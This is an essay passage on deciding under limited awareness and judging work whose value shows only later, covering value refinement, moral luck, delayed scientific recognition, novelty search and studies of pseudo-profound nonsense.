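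*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists several conditions for Good's theorem. One is that your actions don't affect how likely the relevant facts are to be true. The theorem can also fail when other people react to what you learn. For example, a rival buyer who sees you inspecting a house carefully may guess that it is a bargain and raise his offer.

Limited awareness creates another exception. In *The value of information under unawareness*, Galanis considers someone who has correct probabilities for everything he is aware of and understands his options and their payoffs. Information can still make him worse off on average, because he misunderstands what changes in his own awareness reveal. In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2016) defines a separate value for becoming aware of new possibilities and proves that it and the value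 of information add up to a constant, so one falls as the other rises. This suggests that when people have overlooked something important, careful research into the possibilities they already know about may be worth less than they expect.

Good's theorem concerns facts about the world and assumes that people know what they value. Alex London and Aydin Mohseni prove a similar theorem for people who don't. Their example is an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and quarrel over it. At first, each sees only two options, to divide the orange or to fight for all of it. After talking, they realise there are several ways to divide it. The arborist mostly wants the seeds and the baker mostly wants the rind, so they can both get nearly everything they care about.

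London and Mohseni call this value refinement. A person takes one of her options, A, and distinguishes two versions of it. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities she will give the two versions after thinking about them, and let q be the probability she will then give to the first version if she does A. She doesn't yet know any of these numbers, but she has expectations about them. The refinement reflection principle requires her present utility for A to equal the utility she expects it to have after refinement:

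U(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

E stands for the average over everything she thinks she might conclude. If she expects to conclude, after careful thought, that A is better than she now believes, she should raise her estimate of A immediately.

Theorem 4 in the paper adds two conditions. A must be the option she currently thinks best, or tied for best, and she must think there is some chance that its two versions will differ in value. Refining A then increases the expected value of her best option, because the larger of two different numbers is greater than any weighted average of both. If the versions differ, she can choose the better one instead of accepting the average, and if they don't, she loses nothing.

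Suppose the man in the raga class is deciding how to spend his free evenings next year. He values another year of raga lessons at 10 and a year in a choir at 9. Before he enrols, he could spend a few weeks finding out what different lessons involve. He thinks there is a one in two chance that he will discover an important difference between learning to sing and learning to play the drum, with one worth 14 and the other 6. If he would otherwise have been equally likely to take either, their average value is 10, as the principle requires. There is also a one in two chance that he will find no difference and all the lessons will be worth 10.

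He will choose the lessons worth 14 if he finds a difference, and otherwise he will get 10. His expected result is therefore ½ × 14 + ½ × 10 = 12, compared with 10 if he enrols without doing the research. He should do the research if its downsides amount to less than 2.

He could also look into choirs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this would help. If he found one choir worth 9.5 and another worth 8.5, he would still prefer the lessons and would have wasted his time. The research would be useful only if some choir might turn out to be worth more than 10.

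The theorem also assumes he can choose between the versions once he has distinguished them. He can choose singing over drumming. But he may also want to distinguish lessons that lead him to love raga from lessons that leave him bored, and he can't choose which kind he gets. The theorem is therefore more useful for discovering different things to do than how a given thing will turn out.

### When to stop

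In practice, thinking takes time. London and Mohseni assume that each round of refinement brings the same loss, and a smaller expected gain than the round before. It is then best to continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least as large as the loss. If four rounds would bring gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and each brings a loss of 0.6, the man should stop after two, with a total gain of 3 and a total loss of 1.2.

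The assumption that gains shrink is reasonable for someone comparing brochures, but less so for someone learning to hear something new. Suppose the first two rounds would bring the man gains of only 0.1 each, but the third would bring a gain of 5 because he would finally hear how a performance is organised. If each round costs 1, completing all three would bring a net gain of 2.2. But if he looked only at the next round, he would never start. The example breaks the stopping rule's assumption of shrinking gains, so it doesn't show that the rule is wrong, but values that people find hard to recognise may often break that assumption too.

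London and Mohseni also apply refinement to conflicts between values and between people. Someone who can't decide between honesty and kindness may find a way of telling the truth that is better on both counts than anything she had considered, so she doesn't need to weigh one against the other. Refinement can also help people whose interests seem directly opposed. If each side knows what the other expects, and refinement might reveal an option they both prefer, the expected total of their payoffs rises. This doesn't apply to games like chess, where the rules make one player's gain the other's loss. When two people are bargaining over something they can divide, both expect to gain, and they gain most when they care about different parts of it, like the arborist and the baker.

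These results make a good case for thinking before quarrelling, but they are less informative about radically new values. London and Mohseni say they are modelling more precise versions of commitments a person already has, and they set aside experiences that transform her preferences. They treat options she hasn't thought of as refinements of a catch-all option, but the refinement reflection principle then requires her to have a utility for that catch-all before she knows what is in it.

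### Corrupted judgements

The refinement reflection principle also assumes that a person can trust her later judgement. The man may expect that after a year of lessons he will value raga much more highly. He should already raise his estimate of raga if he thinks the lessons will improve his judgement, but not if he thinks they will only make him fond of what he has spent a year on. To apply the principle, he must already have some way of telling insight from manipulation or habit.

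The example with the lessons shows how much depends on this. Suppose that his guide to the different courses is a charismatic teacher who can make a poor course feel like a calling. Whenever the man judges a course to be worth 14, there is a probability p that the teacher has corrupted his judgement and that the course is really worth only 2. His expected result is now:

½ × 10 + ½ × [14 × (1 − p) + 2 × p] = 12 − 6p

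If p is more than 1/3, this is less than 10, and he would do better to enrol without investigating. If investigating also reduces the payoff by 1, it stops being worthwhile once p is more than 1/6. So a fairly small risk of corruption can cancel the benefit of reflection, even though the theorem is correct. The theorem measures what options are worth by the judgements people reach after refining, but here those judgements can be wrong about what the options are worth.

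He can partly protect himself by remembering the risk. If p is 1/2, a course he judges to be worth 14 has an expected value of only 8, and he could join the choir instead. But a skilful teacher would also remove his doubts, just as the altruist's novel would leave her sure that it had improved her. He should therefore estimate p before he meets the teacher, perhaps by asking pupils who have given up the lessons.

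The phrase "really worth 2" is also harder to explain if a person's values depend on what he would favour after ideal reflection, since he may be unsure which idealisation procedure sets the standard. The calculation still shows how reliable his investigation has to be by that standard.

### A number for the catch-all

A person who wants to include undiscovered values in a decision needs to know how likely she is to discover one and how much it would be worth. Statisticians have long studied the first question for biologists who want to know how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2022) applies these statistical methods to people who can't describe what they might discover. Such a person can't assign a probability to any particular discovery, but she can still ask how likely the next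 thing she meets is to be new to her.

Suppose that she has met T things so far, and that N of them were new to her when she met them. One well-known rule gives the chance that the next will be new as:

(α·N + θ) / (T + θ)

The number θ reflects how much novelty she expected at the start, and α reflects how much each discovery leads her to expect others. Schipper compares the process to drawing balls from an urn that at first contains only a black ball, which stands for something new. When the agent draws a coloured ball, which stands for something familiar, she puts it back with another of the same colour, making that colour more likely next time. When she draws a black ball, she puts it back with a ball of a new colour and some extra black weight.

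Suppose she has seen 20 performances at arts festivals, and 5 of them introduced her to a new kind of art. In the oldest version of the rule, which the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, α is 0 and θ is 1. The chance that the next performance she sees will be of a new kind is then 1/21, or about 5%. If α is ½ and θ is still 1, the chance is 3.5/21, or about 17%. Both versions also satisfy reverse Bayesianism, and she can't tell from her experience which to use. Schipper shows how an observer could work out her values of α and θ from the bets she is willing to make, but this only identifies what she believes, not what she should believe.

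The rule also assumes that the order in which things turn up doesn't matter. That is reasonable if she goes to similar festivals every year, but it doesn't fit the history of art well, because nobody could have invented cinema before photography, and each new art changes which others are possible. Moral discoveries probably depend on one another in similar ways.

Even a reliable probability of an unforeseen outcome would not measure its value. If Paul is right, people can decide only by how much they value discovery in general. Karni and Vierø similarly interpret a person's utility for a catch-all as how much she likes surprises. Steele and Stefánsson think she can also learn from past surprises of the same kind. A policy-maker might give unknown side effects a negative utility because the unforeseen results of earlier technologies were often harmful disruptions. But somebody else could cite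 antibiotics and the internet as counterexamples, so the policy-maker also has to decide which technologies to count. Someone considering parenthood could ask parents what surprised them, though their answers raise the same doubts as the testimony of Paul's vampires.

But a person may not need an exact number, because only differences between the options matter. If the man thinks raga lessons and the choir are equally likely to lead to something he can't now imagine, and has no reason to expect a better discovery from either, the catch-all makes no difference to his choice. If he thinks the choir is 5 percentage points more likely to lead to such a discovery, and the lessons are otherwise ahead by 1, he should choose the choir only if he thinks the discovery would be worth more than 20, which is twice the value of the lessons. He can compare that figure with the best surprises he has had,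 though this won't help much if what he is missing is unlike any of them.

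## Projects whose worth is recognised only later

A person's list of good surprises includes only the ones she has noticed. In 1895 Auguste and Louis Lumière made a film, less than a minute long, of workers walking out through the gate of the Lumière factory in Lyon. Film historians now treasure it, but a spectator in 1895 could easily have taken it for a clever toy.

A spectator who dismissed an early film may have overlooked something good already on the screen. Or perhaps the film's importance depended on events that hadn't happened yet. Or perhaps most of what people now love in cinema did not exist until they had been making and watching films for some years. Which explanation is right matters to anyone judging an obscure project today, because looking harder at it would help only if its worth is already there to see.

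### Worth that depends on what happens next

The American philosopher Arthur Danto studied descriptions that become available only with hindsight. As *What did Danto show?* explains, he imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything as it happens and writes it all down. In 1618 the Chronicler could have recorded exactly how Protestant nobles threw the emperor's officials out of a window in Prague. But the Chronicler could not have written "The Thirty Years War begins", because nobody could know that the war would last thirty years. Danto called this a narrative sentence, meaning one that describes an event by referring to a later one.

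"The Lumières made one of the first films in the history of cinema" is also a narrative sentence. A spectator in 1895 could have studied every frame of the film and still not known that the sentence was true.

Danto's examples concern historical significance, which is different from worth. The events in Prague were very significant, but they led to millions of deaths. The same reasoning still applies to worth when a thing is good because of what it leads to. In 1958 the chemists William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a safer and quicker way to make graphite oxide. The unchanged method became far more valuable after 2004, when physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, because chemists could use graphite oxide to make similar sheets.

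It is harder to say whether the Lumières' film has become a better film. People who love cinema may only be glad that cinema began, much as Wallace's scholar is glad that her college exists.

Sometimes people have the evidence in front of them but lack the idea they need to use it. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent many hours looking for fossils in Cwm Idwal, a valley in north Wales, and noticed none of the scratched rocks and stranded boulders that a glacier had left there. Darwin later wrote that the valley showed its history as plainly as a burnt-down house does. Some old astronomical photographs include black holes, though the astronomers who took them had no concept of a black hole.

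*What did Danto show?* uses these cases to separate two obstacles that Danto's followers often treat together. In Prague, the relevant fact was not yet settled (assuming, as Danto did, that the future is open), whereas in Cwm Idwal the glacier had long since shaped the valley, but observers lacked the concept they needed to recognise this. The paper also rejects Danto's view that the problem is special to history. When a population splits in two, for example, no biologist can tell whether a new species has begun, because that depends on what happens to the two groups over many generations.

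The paper concludes that all this has little practical importance. Scientists already know that they must wait for unsettled facts, and they should keep investigating anyway, because people usually arrive at new concepts by investigating. That is good advice for scientists, but someone deciding which projects to support can't always wait. If a project's worth depends on later events, she can only estimate how likely those events are. If a concept is missing, it may help to show the project to people from other fields. For example, a Swiss naturalist who knew living glaciers might have recognised the marks in Cwm Idwal within minutes.

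### Goods that arrive with a practice

Some goods are hard to see from outside because people find them only by taking part. Alasdair MacIntyre's example, in *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), is a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess but badly wants sweets. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing once a week, and another 50 cents' worth for winning. As long as the child plays only for sweets, the child has reason to cheat whenever nobody will notice. With luck, the child will in time come to enjoy the analysis, imagination and competitive intensity of chess and play for those instead, and would then gain nothing by cheating.

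MacIntyre calls the sweets an external good, because there are other ways to get them. The goods the child discovers are internal to chess. People can have them only by playing chess or a very similar game, and can describe them only with examples from such games. A practice, in his sense, is a complex cooperative activity in which people achieve internal goods by trying to meet its standards of excellence. As they do, their abilities and their ideas of what is worth achieving grow. Chess and architecture are practices, but bricklaying is not, and neither is noughts and crosses.

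MacIntyre concludes that people without experience of a practice are incompetent to judge its internal goods. A beginner has to accept that her own taste is inadequate. He says he would never have learned to hear Bartók's last quartets if he had not accepted this about himself when he started listening to music.

This claim is slightly too strong. An outsider can't tell how good a game of chess was, but she can see that the child has stopped cheating and keeps playing when the sweets run out. That is some evidence that the child has found something worthwhile in chess, but it is not conclusive, since people also keep playing slot machines long after they have stopped winning.

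The child learning chess also has an advantage that the founders of a practice lack, because chess already has rules, good players and centuries of recorded games. MacIntyre says that the goals of every practice change over its history. Medieval painters of saints made icons without asking whether the face resembled the saint's. Some fifteenth-century painters aimed at likeness, and Rembrandt combined the two in portraits that MacIntyre describes as icons "of a new and hitherto inconceivable kind". If he is right, even an excellent judge of icons could not have told a patron in 1300 what portrait painting would eventually be good for.

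In *The Practice of Value*, the philosopher Joseph Raz (2001) goes further and argues that some values do not exist until there is a practice to sustain them. He calls this the special social dependence thesis. Opera began at a particular time, and understanding what an opera is partly means knowing what makes one good, such as the way the words and the music enrich each other. Raz therefore finds it natural to think that operatic excellence came into being along with opera. He also asks whether it makes sense to regard Haydn's transformation of the string quartet as the discovery of an excellence that nobody had noticed before.

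One could argue that the excellence of a good quartet was always possible, and that before there was a practice of writing them people merely lacked access to it, as they might lack the sensitivity to enjoy a mountain. Raz accepts something like this for mountains, whose beauty doesn't depend on anyone's practices even though appreciating it does. He thinks quartets are different because nobody can write a good one without some idea of what a quartet should be, and people get such ideas from a shared practice. This explains why quartets depend on a practice, but it is less clear that their excellence must begin when the practice does. Raz himself admits some awkwardness in talking of values as existing at all.

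His thesis does not cover simple sensory pleasures, the beauty of nature, the worth of people, or values such as freedom that people can have without knowing it. It also does not make values relative to a society. Greek tragedy needed Athenian practices to come into being, but it is still excellent now that those practices have gone, and anyone can appreciate its excellence. The existence of a practice does not guarantee that it is good. The practices that make close friendship possible also allow new kinds of betrayal, and people have to settle by argument whether a practice is good.

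If Raz is right, a society that never develops cinema is not wasting a value that already exists. He says the same about a wonderful friendship that two people never form. Their lives may be poorer without it, but no good thing has gone unappreciated. A patron of a new art is then helping to create an excellence, and can't be blamed for failing to see it before it existed.

A person can judge early attempts at a new kind of work by comparing them with established kinds. Raz's example is Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, which falls between a novel and reporting. Readers could ask what it gained and lost by departing from the standards of each. A spectator in 1895 could have compared a film with a photograph or a play. Such comparisons become less useful the more a new kind of work differs from existing ones.

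The founders' own predictions deserve little trust. Raz says that new forms of the good take shape slowly and usually end up quite different from the vision that inspired them. Opera fits this description. The Florentine scholars and musicians who helped create it around 1600 were trying to recover the way they believed the ancient Greeks had performed tragedy. They were probably wrong about the Greeks, and they would hardly have foreseen Wagner's operas. Their project succeeded for reasons they could not have given when they began.

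### What Gauguin could have known

Haydn wrote most of his quartets while a prince was paying his salary. Other people have risked far more on work whose worth was not yet established, and sometimes they have put other people's interests at risk too. Bernard Williams's essay *Moral Luck*, which Information Philosopher reproduces, describes a painter who abandons people with strong claims on him, though he cares about them, so that he can live where he can paint. Williams calls the painter Gauguin but does not tie him to the historical facts.

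Williams argues that only success can justify Gauguin's choice. Gauguin has grounds for thinking he was right to go if he becomes the painter he hoped to be, but not if he turns out to have no great gift. Williams adds that even a successful Gauguin may have no justification to offer the people he hurt, who can go on resenting him with good reason.

How a project fails also matters. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops Gauguin from ever painting again, he will never learn whether he was wrong. The injury is extrinsic to his project, so it leaves his choice neither justified nor unjustified. If he reaches Tahiti and paints badly for twenty years, the failure is intrinsic and shows that the project was empty. The same distinction helps in judging abandoned projects in general. If a laboratory closes because its sponsor goes bankrupt, the closure does not show that its research was worthless.

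Williams considers whether a rule could have justified Gauguin in advance. A rule that allows great artists to leave their families is useless to someone who doesn't yet know whether he is one. A rule that allows anyone convinced of his own greatness to leave would also cover people who are deluded. And if the rule requires the conviction to be reasonable, Williams asks whether Gauguin is supposed to consult professors of art.

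Before he sailed to Tahiti, the historical Gauguin had painted for well over a decade, learned from Camille Pissarro and shown his work at several Impressionist exhibitions. He could compare his pictures with those of painters he admired and ask their opinion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* allows that he might have had good reason to think he was talented. But he could not be sure what would come of his talent, or whether leaving his family would help it develop.

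Suppose that ten of every hundred painters with a record like Gauguin's would produce great work if they left. Gauguin could reasonably believe that he was one of the hundred, but he had no good reason to be confident that he was one of the ten. Success in Tahiti would also not show how many of the ten would have done equally well if they had stayed within reach of their children.

Williams has a deeper reason for relying on success. If Gauguin succeeds, painting will give his life much of its meaning, and he will judge his choice from within that life. He therefore can't regret the choice at the most basic level. This explains why he will be glad he went, but his gladness doesn't show that he was right to go, any more than the gladness of Parfit's young mother shows that she was right to have a child so young.

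Nagel makes a similar objection in *Moral Luck*, his reply to Williams. If success settles how Gauguin feels about his life but gives him no justification to offer other people, perhaps those feelings are not moral ones. A moral judgement made afterwards would imply a conditional judgement that anyone could have made beforehand, such as that leaving his family is justified if he becomes a great painter and unforgivable if he doesn't.

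Nagel thinks that luck affects moral judgement in other cases. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, as she runs back upstairs, that she has done something terrible if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't. Leaders of a revolution know in advance that they will have caused useless suffering if they lose. But he also thinks that some acts are so bad or so risky that no result could justify them.

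Williams answers that Nagel expects too much of moral justification. In politics, people can approve of a decision and the person who made it while accepting that those who were cheated or hurt have a just complaint. Gauguin's family would then be entitled to reject a justification that the rest of us accept. This is a fair point about how to judge him afterwards, but it doesn't help him decide whether to go.

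The conditional judgement is more useful to him if he adds a probability. He knows what would count as success, roughly how likely it is, and who will suffer if he is wrong. Nagel thinks the outcome matters, but accepts that people can also assess a choice by what the chooser could have known. Only this kind of assessment can guide a decision, because the outcome isn't known when someone has to decide.

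Williams says that in ordinary choices, people who regret how they deliberated, rather than how things turned out, express this by resolving to deliberate better next time. This makes sense only if they will face more choices of the same kind. Gauguin has one life to stake and will learn little from the result that he can use again, but a patron who supports fifty painters can find out which signs of promise were reliable and choose better among the next fifty.

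### How well contemporaries spot later worth

Late recognition is best documented in science, because scientists cite each other's papers and the citations are counted. The Dutch researcher Anthony van Raan gave the name "sleeping beauty" to a paper that goes almost unnoticed for years and then attracts a lot of attention. He described such papers by how long they go almost unnoticed, how few citations they get during that time, and how many they get in the following four years.

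Earlier researchers had to choose arbitrary cut-offs, such as ten years with few citations, to decide which papers counted as sleeping beauties. Qing Ke and colleagues avoid this in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), which covers 22 million papers from more than a century of the natural and social sciences. They plot a paper's citations for each year and draw a straight line from the point for the year of publication to the point for the year in which citations peak. For each year up to the peak, they subtract the paper's citations from the value on the line, then divide the result by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none). The sum is the paper's beauty coefficient.

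Suppose a paper gets no citations for ten years and then peaks at 20 the following year. The line rises by 2 a year, so the gaps between it and the paper's citations are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and the coefficient is 90. If the paper goes uncited for twenty years before the same peak, the coefficient is 190. A paper whose citations rise along the line scores 0.

In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, Ke and colleagues found that delayed recognition is a matter of degree, with no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, and that it is less rare than earlier studies had suggested. The papers that scored highest for delayed recognition include the 1958 graphite oxide paper and the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete. Often, researchers in a different discipline brought a neglected paper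 to attention. Ke and colleagues also point out that the standard models of citation can't predict these cases, because those models imply that a paper which attracts little notice early on will never attract much.

These findings could encourage anyone whose work has been ignored, but *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) reports that a paper's chance of later recognition falls steeply the longer it goes almost uncited. A paper ignored for thirty years is therefore less likely to be recognised than one ignored for five.

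Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined whether unusual work is especially likely to be recognised late. They took 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001 and counted an article as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and as more novel if the two journals were remote from each other. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the top 1% most cited, but their citation counts also varied more. These papers took longer to gain recognition, were less likely to be among the most cited over a short period, and tended to appear in less prestigious journals than one would expect. A funding body that judged researchers by their citations over the last two or three years would therefore tend to turn away some of the people whose work would matter most.

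However, citations measure how much other researchers use or discuss a paper, not its worth. A famous mistake can collect hundreds of citations from people correcting it. A late surge in citations may also reflect a change in fashion. Citing a new combination of journals is also only one kind of originality. A paper that solved an old mathematical problem with a startling argument, but cited only the usual journals, would not count as novel on this measure.

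The record of failures is incomplete too. Databases include papers that nobody cited, but not the projects that ran out of money or the manuscripts that every journal rejected. Histories of art are even more selective, because few people write biographies of painters who left their families and painted badly.

Even a complete record could mislead someone who read it carelessly. Suppose that a field produces 10,000 papers in a year. Readers welcome 1,000 of them, of which 50 prove important, and ignore the other 9,000, of which 45 prove important. Readers have then ignored nearly half of the important papers at first, but an ignored paper has only a 1 in 200 chance of being important, compared with 1 in 20 for a welcomed one. Their judgement is therefore worth consulting even though it misses many important papers.

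A more direct test is to have experts judge ideas before and after they are carried out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si and colleagues did this for research on language models, using ideas from human experts and from a system built on a 2024 language model. In an earlier study, reviewers who didn't know each idea's source had rated the model's ideas as more novel. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which expert reviewers scored without knowing where the idea had come from.

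*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) sets out how the average scores, on a ten-point scale, changed between the proposal and the finished work:

| Measure | Model's ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone had tried the ideas, reviewers gave the model's ideas an average effectiveness score of 6.00 and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the averages were 4.13 and 4.78. The final difference is too small to show that the human ideas were better, but the model's large lead had disappeared. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* reports that scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures.

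Si and colleagues checked whether the researchers had spoiled the model's ideas by altering them, and ruled this out. The reviewers of the papers could see from the results whether a method worked, which the reviewers of the proposals had often had to guess. Language models have improved enormously since then, so the scores are a poor guide to the quality of their ideas today. But the study still shows that reviewers can be impressed by ideas that do not hold up after a few weeks of work.

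The study covers only a short period. A 100-hour trial can show that a method doesn't work, but no such trial in 1958 could have shown that graphite oxide would matter fifty years later.

### Searching without a destination

If people are bad at recognising promising ideas, they might do better to look for variety instead. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried a version of this in 2008, and *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reports fuller tests. The tests used simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. A program made small random changes to the robots' control systems, selected some of the robots, and repeated the process on copies of those for many generations.

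The usual way to evolve robots that can solve a maze is to select those that finish closest to the exit. This works badly in a deceptive maze, where a dead end lies close to the exit and the real route first leads away from it. Robots that enter the dead end score well, so the program keeps breeding them.

Novelty search ignores the exit when selecting robots. It records where each robot finishes and measures the average distance from that point to the nearest points where other robots, past and present, have finished. The robots with the largest averages have gone somewhere new, and the program breeds from them. Once robots have filled the dead end, finishing there gives a low average, so the search spreads to the rest of the maze.

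Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times. In a maze of medium difficulty, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average to produce a robot that reached the exit, while selecting for closeness to the exit needed about 56,000. In a harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of the 40 runs and selecting for closeness in only 3. Choosing robots at random succeeded in 4, so selecting for closeness was no better than random selection in that maze.

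The two mazes were small and enclosed, so a search for new places was bound to cover most of them eventually. When Lehman and Stanley opened a gap in the outer wall, robots could score well by wandering off in endless new directions, and novelty search hardly ever found the exit. Most real fields of inquiry are also unbounded, so a composer who only wanted to be different could keep writing new pieces all her life without writing one worth hearing.

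The designers also chose what would count as new. They compared the robots' final positions because they knew position matters in a maze. If they had compared how often each robot turned left, they would have rewarded plenty of variety but probably found few exits. Anyone who tries to encourage variety in art or research has to make the same choice while knowing much less about which differences matter.

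Finally, Lehman and Stanley knew where the exit was, and could stop when a robot reached it. Patrons of a new art may not notice when an artist makes something valuable. The experiment is good evidence that following apparent progress can be a bad way to find something, but it doesn't show how people would recognise what they had found.

### Many small bets

This evidence supports putting some resources into a variety of unproven projects. Suppose that a foundation can afford 20 projects, each with a 1 in 10 chance of proving important. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But suppose that all 20 depend on the same theory, which has a 1 in 10 chance of being true, and that they will all succeed if it is true and fail if it isn't. The probability that at least one succeeds is then 10%, and adding more projects that depend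 on the theory doesn't raise it. To improve its chances by funding more projects, the foundation has to choose ones that would fail for different reasons.

None of this is a reason for faith in a particular obscure project. The foundation can expect about 18 of its 20 projects to fail, and it doesn't know which. The founders may all be equally sure of success, and equally able to name a neglected genius who was once in the same position.

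Some projects can't be funded as one of many small bets. A particle accelerator needs most of its money before it can produce anything, so partly building twenty of them would be useless. Individuals have the same difficulty because they can't try many lives at once. Gauguin, though, could have spent a few summers painting abroad before deciding whether to leave for good.

Short trials make a collection of projects cheaper, since the foundation can drop ideas that plainly don't work and spend more on the rest. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* mentions a related proposal, to use the results of experiments to improve ideas further. But if the foundation keeps only the projects that do well in a trial, it is again selecting for apparent progress, and it will lose those that have to seem to move away from their goal at first. It could set aside a fixed share of its budget for projects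 that look unpromising but differ from everything else it supports. The right size for that share depends on how often such projects succeed, and the surviving records are too incomplete to settle that.

Preserving an unsuccessful project is much cheaper than continuing it. Hummers and Offeman's paper takes up a single page of a chemistry journal, and libraries still had it when physicists isolated graphene about half a century later. Nobody had to keep paying the two chemists in the meantime in case that happened.

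## Telling the profound from nonsense

A library can keep thousands of neglected papers without deciding which are any good, but nobody has time to study them all. Some obscure work is hard to follow because its subject is hard, and some because there is nothing in it to understand. The two can feel the same to a reader who can't follow either.

### Nonsense and difficulty

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit by the speaker's indifference to whether what he says is true. In *Deeper into Bullshit*, G. A. Cohen replies that this misses a kind common in academic writing, since an honest disciple can read nonsense, believe it and repeat it sincerely. He therefore looks for the fault in the text and calls it unclarifiable unclarity. A text has this fault if it is obscure and nobody can make it clear, because any clear version says something else.

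Unlike nonsense, difficult work can be clarified. A page of general relativity is obscure to most people, but a physicist can restate it, work out what it predicts and teach it to a student over several years. Similarly, Cohen thinks the way to defend Hegel is to show that his sentences make sense to a resourceful reader, not that he cared about the truth.

Cohen offers a test, which he credits to Arthur Brown. If adding or removing a "not" makes no difference to how plausible someone finds a statement, that person has not understood it. For example, few people would find "wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" any more or less convincing than "wholeness does not quiet infinite phenomena". But most people would react the same way to "every elliptic curve over the rational numbers is modular", which is a famous theorem, and its negation. So the test can show an outsider that he hasn't understood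 a statement, but not whether the statement is nonsense.

He would do better to try it on people who say they have understood, showing half of them the original statement and the other half a version with "not" inserted. Number theorists would spot the false version immediately. If a guru's followers accepted both versions, he would have good evidence that they had understood nothing. If they objected to the altered version, he would learn less, since they might have memorised the original. Music can't be negated, but the man bored by raga could play his friend a recording with its passages in the wrong order and see whether the friend notices.

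Cohen makes an exception for good poetry, which may be impossible to clarify and still prompt valuable thoughts. Some Chan Buddhist riddles may qualify too. In one, a teacher is asked what Buddha is and answers that mind is Buddha. In another, the answer is that there is no mind and no Buddha. A student who took these answers as statements of doctrine would have trouble with Cohen's test, but the teacher may only want to jolt him out of looking for a doctrine. Cohen also warns that a few suggestive passages can lead readers to expect too much of the rest of a text.

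According to Prospect, Frankfurt objected that Cohen refuses to say what "clear" means. The objection is fair, though people can often agree that an explanation has helped them without defining clarity. A more practical difficulty is that everyone's failure to clarify a text so far doesn't prove that it can't be clarified. In 1734 George Berkeley mocked the infinitely small quantities of the new calculus as "ghosts of departed quantities". He was right that mathematicians could not explain them, and it took more than a century to give calculus a clear foundation. In the meantime, calculus kept giving correct answers about planets and pendulums, which was a good reason to think it wasn't nonsense.

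Sincere people can drift into nonsense. Cohen quotes a letter from Michael Otsuka about academics who want to be profound. They can see that their clear sentences are not profound, and some of their obscure ones turn out to be shallow once somebody clarifies them. So the only sentences they can go on believing to be profound are the ones nobody can clarify.

### The impression of depth

It is easy to make a sentence seem deep. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) used sentences from two websites that randomly combine impressive words into grammatical sentences, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". In their first study, 279 Canadian undergraduates rated ten such sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. Only 18%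 of the students gave an average rating below 2, and 27% gave one above 3. *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio* reports an average of 2.66 from another sample.

These figures probably make people look more gullible than they are. A student who ticked boxes at random would average 3, so carelessness raises the score. More than a third of the students failed a check on whether they had read some instructions, although excluding them made little difference to the results. The researchers also asked everyone to think about what each sentence might mean, which suggests that it has a meaning.

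People did better when they had something to compare the random sentences with. In the fourth study, over 200 Americans rated ten random sentences and ten motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", for profundity. The quotations averaged 3.13 and the random sentences 2.29. The gap was smaller in the third study, where random sentences and vague tweets by the wellness author Deepak Chopra together averaged 2.72, compared with 3.05 for the quotations and 1.44 for plain statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". So on average people could tell the quotations from the nonsense, but they rated the nonsense far above obvious truths.

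Part of the explanation is that some people tend to find whatever they read profound. In the fourth study, people who rated the random sentences highly also tended to rate the quotations highly, with a correlation of 0.43. People who did well on reasoning problems gave the random sentences lower ratings. They may also have been better at telling the two kinds apart, but that link was significant only in the third study and not in the full sample of the fourth. *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior*, which surveyed over a thousand Swedes, suggests that the two responses differ in some important way. People who found random sentences meaningful were less likely than others to help charities, while people who found genuinely profound statements meaningful were more likely to.

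Outside the laboratory, readers usually know who wrote a text, and this can make them worse at telling the profound from nonsense. Dan Sperber (2010), in *The Guru Effect*, argues that readers of admired authors too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". A reader who trusts an author will assume that an obscure passage is worth the effort. He may work at it until he finds a meaning and credit the author with it, or find none and blame himself. Either way, he may tell other people that the author is deep, and they will then read the text with even more trust. Sperber thinks admiration can grow out of control this way across a whole population.

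MacIntyre advised beginners in an art to accept that their own taste was inadequate. This is awkward for them, because a guru also depends on followers who believe their own understanding is inadequate.

The largest test of such effects is *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* by Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022). They showed meaningless passages to 10,195 people in 24 countries, attributing one to a scientist and another to a spiritual guru. On a seven-point scale, people rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points more credible on average, and the scientist had the advantage in every country. Religious people favoured the scientist less strongly. It is usually sensible to trust a scientist more than a guru on factual questions, but these passages contained no claims to trust.

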